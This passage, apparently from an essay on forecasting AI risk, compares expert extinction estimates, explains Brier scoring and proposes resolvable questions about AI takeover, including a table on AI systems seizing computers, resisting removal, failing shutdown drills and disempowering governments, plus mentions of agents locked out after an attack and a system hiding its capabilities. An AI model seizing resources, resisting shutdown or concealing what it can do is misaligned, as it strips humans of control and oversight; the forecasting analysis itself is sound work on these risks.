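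Lists of experts' estimates make these problems worse. Axios set Hubinger's figure beside the 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, and the 25 per cent chance Amodei gave in 2025 of things going "really, really badly". Windows Central had restated Amodei's figure as a 25 per cent chance of AI "dooming us all", but things could go really badly without humanity becoming extinct. An earlier headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), combined a takeover with the deaths of "many or most" people. The probability of takeover alone could be higher, because it would include takeovers that most people survive.

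Even one person's estimates may not be comparable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years, and elsewhere putting the risk of "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent. The second estimate has no date and may cover outcomes other than extinction, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Rewriting an ambiguous question

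Gold objects to Hubinger giving a number at all. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so no field has a record of predicting one, and the public may mistake a guess for an expert estimate.

Scoring makes the problem worse. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If humanity survives, a 10 per cent forecast of extinction scores 0.01 and a forecast of zero scores a perfect 0. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would always say zero.

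Forecasters can still build a track record by forecasting the earlier steps. The invented question "Could AI take over by 2035?" does not specify whether it is about an ability or an event, what would count as taking over, or who would decide. The replacement questions below all have a deadline of 31 December 2035. In them, "the panel" means a group of independent experts, chosen in advance, with access to companies' unreleased models and test results.

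| Target | Replacement question | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems | Will the panel find that an AI system beats the best humans at hacking, persuasion or scientific research, and plans with an accurate model of what power would bring it? | Evidence about how a system plans may be hard to interpret |
| Takeover capability | Will the panel put at 10 per cent or more the chance that the AI systems then running would disempower humanity if they all tried together, against the defences then in place? | The panel may be wrong, or a system may hide what it can do |
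| Serious attempt | Will AI systems seize computers or equipment without permission, keep them for a week after people try to remove them, and do $10 billion of damage, with the panel finding that they acted partly to gain power? | A quieter attempt would not count |
| Point of no return | Will any of the ten largest AI data centres fail a live drill to shut down every AI system on the site within an hour? | The drill tests only one way of reducing the risk |
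| Disempowerment | Will AI systems hold power over every national government for a full year, with no group of people able to take it back? | People might recover later, and the panel might not be free to answer |
| Extinction | Will AI systems have caused the death of every human? | Nobody could record a yes |

The July attack would not have counted as a serious attempt under these rules, because it did little damage and Hugging Face locked the agents out. The botnet Amodei described would probably count if the agents built it partly to gain power and not just because a criminal told them to.

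Forecasters should also answer some of the questions conditionally. For Ines and Omar, the answers might be:

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover capability | 10% | 90% |
| A serious attempt, given that capability | 80% | 20% |
| Takeover, given both | 75% | 33% |
| Product | 6% | 6% |

The forecasters could answer the question about attempts twice more, first assuming that the United States passes a law by 2028 requiring outside testing of advanced AI, then assuming that it doesn't. The difference between the answers would not measure the law's effect exactly, because governments might pass such a law only after a frightening incident. The forecasters would have to say whether they had allowed for that.

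If the panel found in 2031 that AI systems had takeover capability, Ines would score 0.81 on that question and Omar 0.01. If no serious attempt followed by the end of 2035, that would count against Ines's 80 per cent as well, though less heavily if the systems had good reason to wait.
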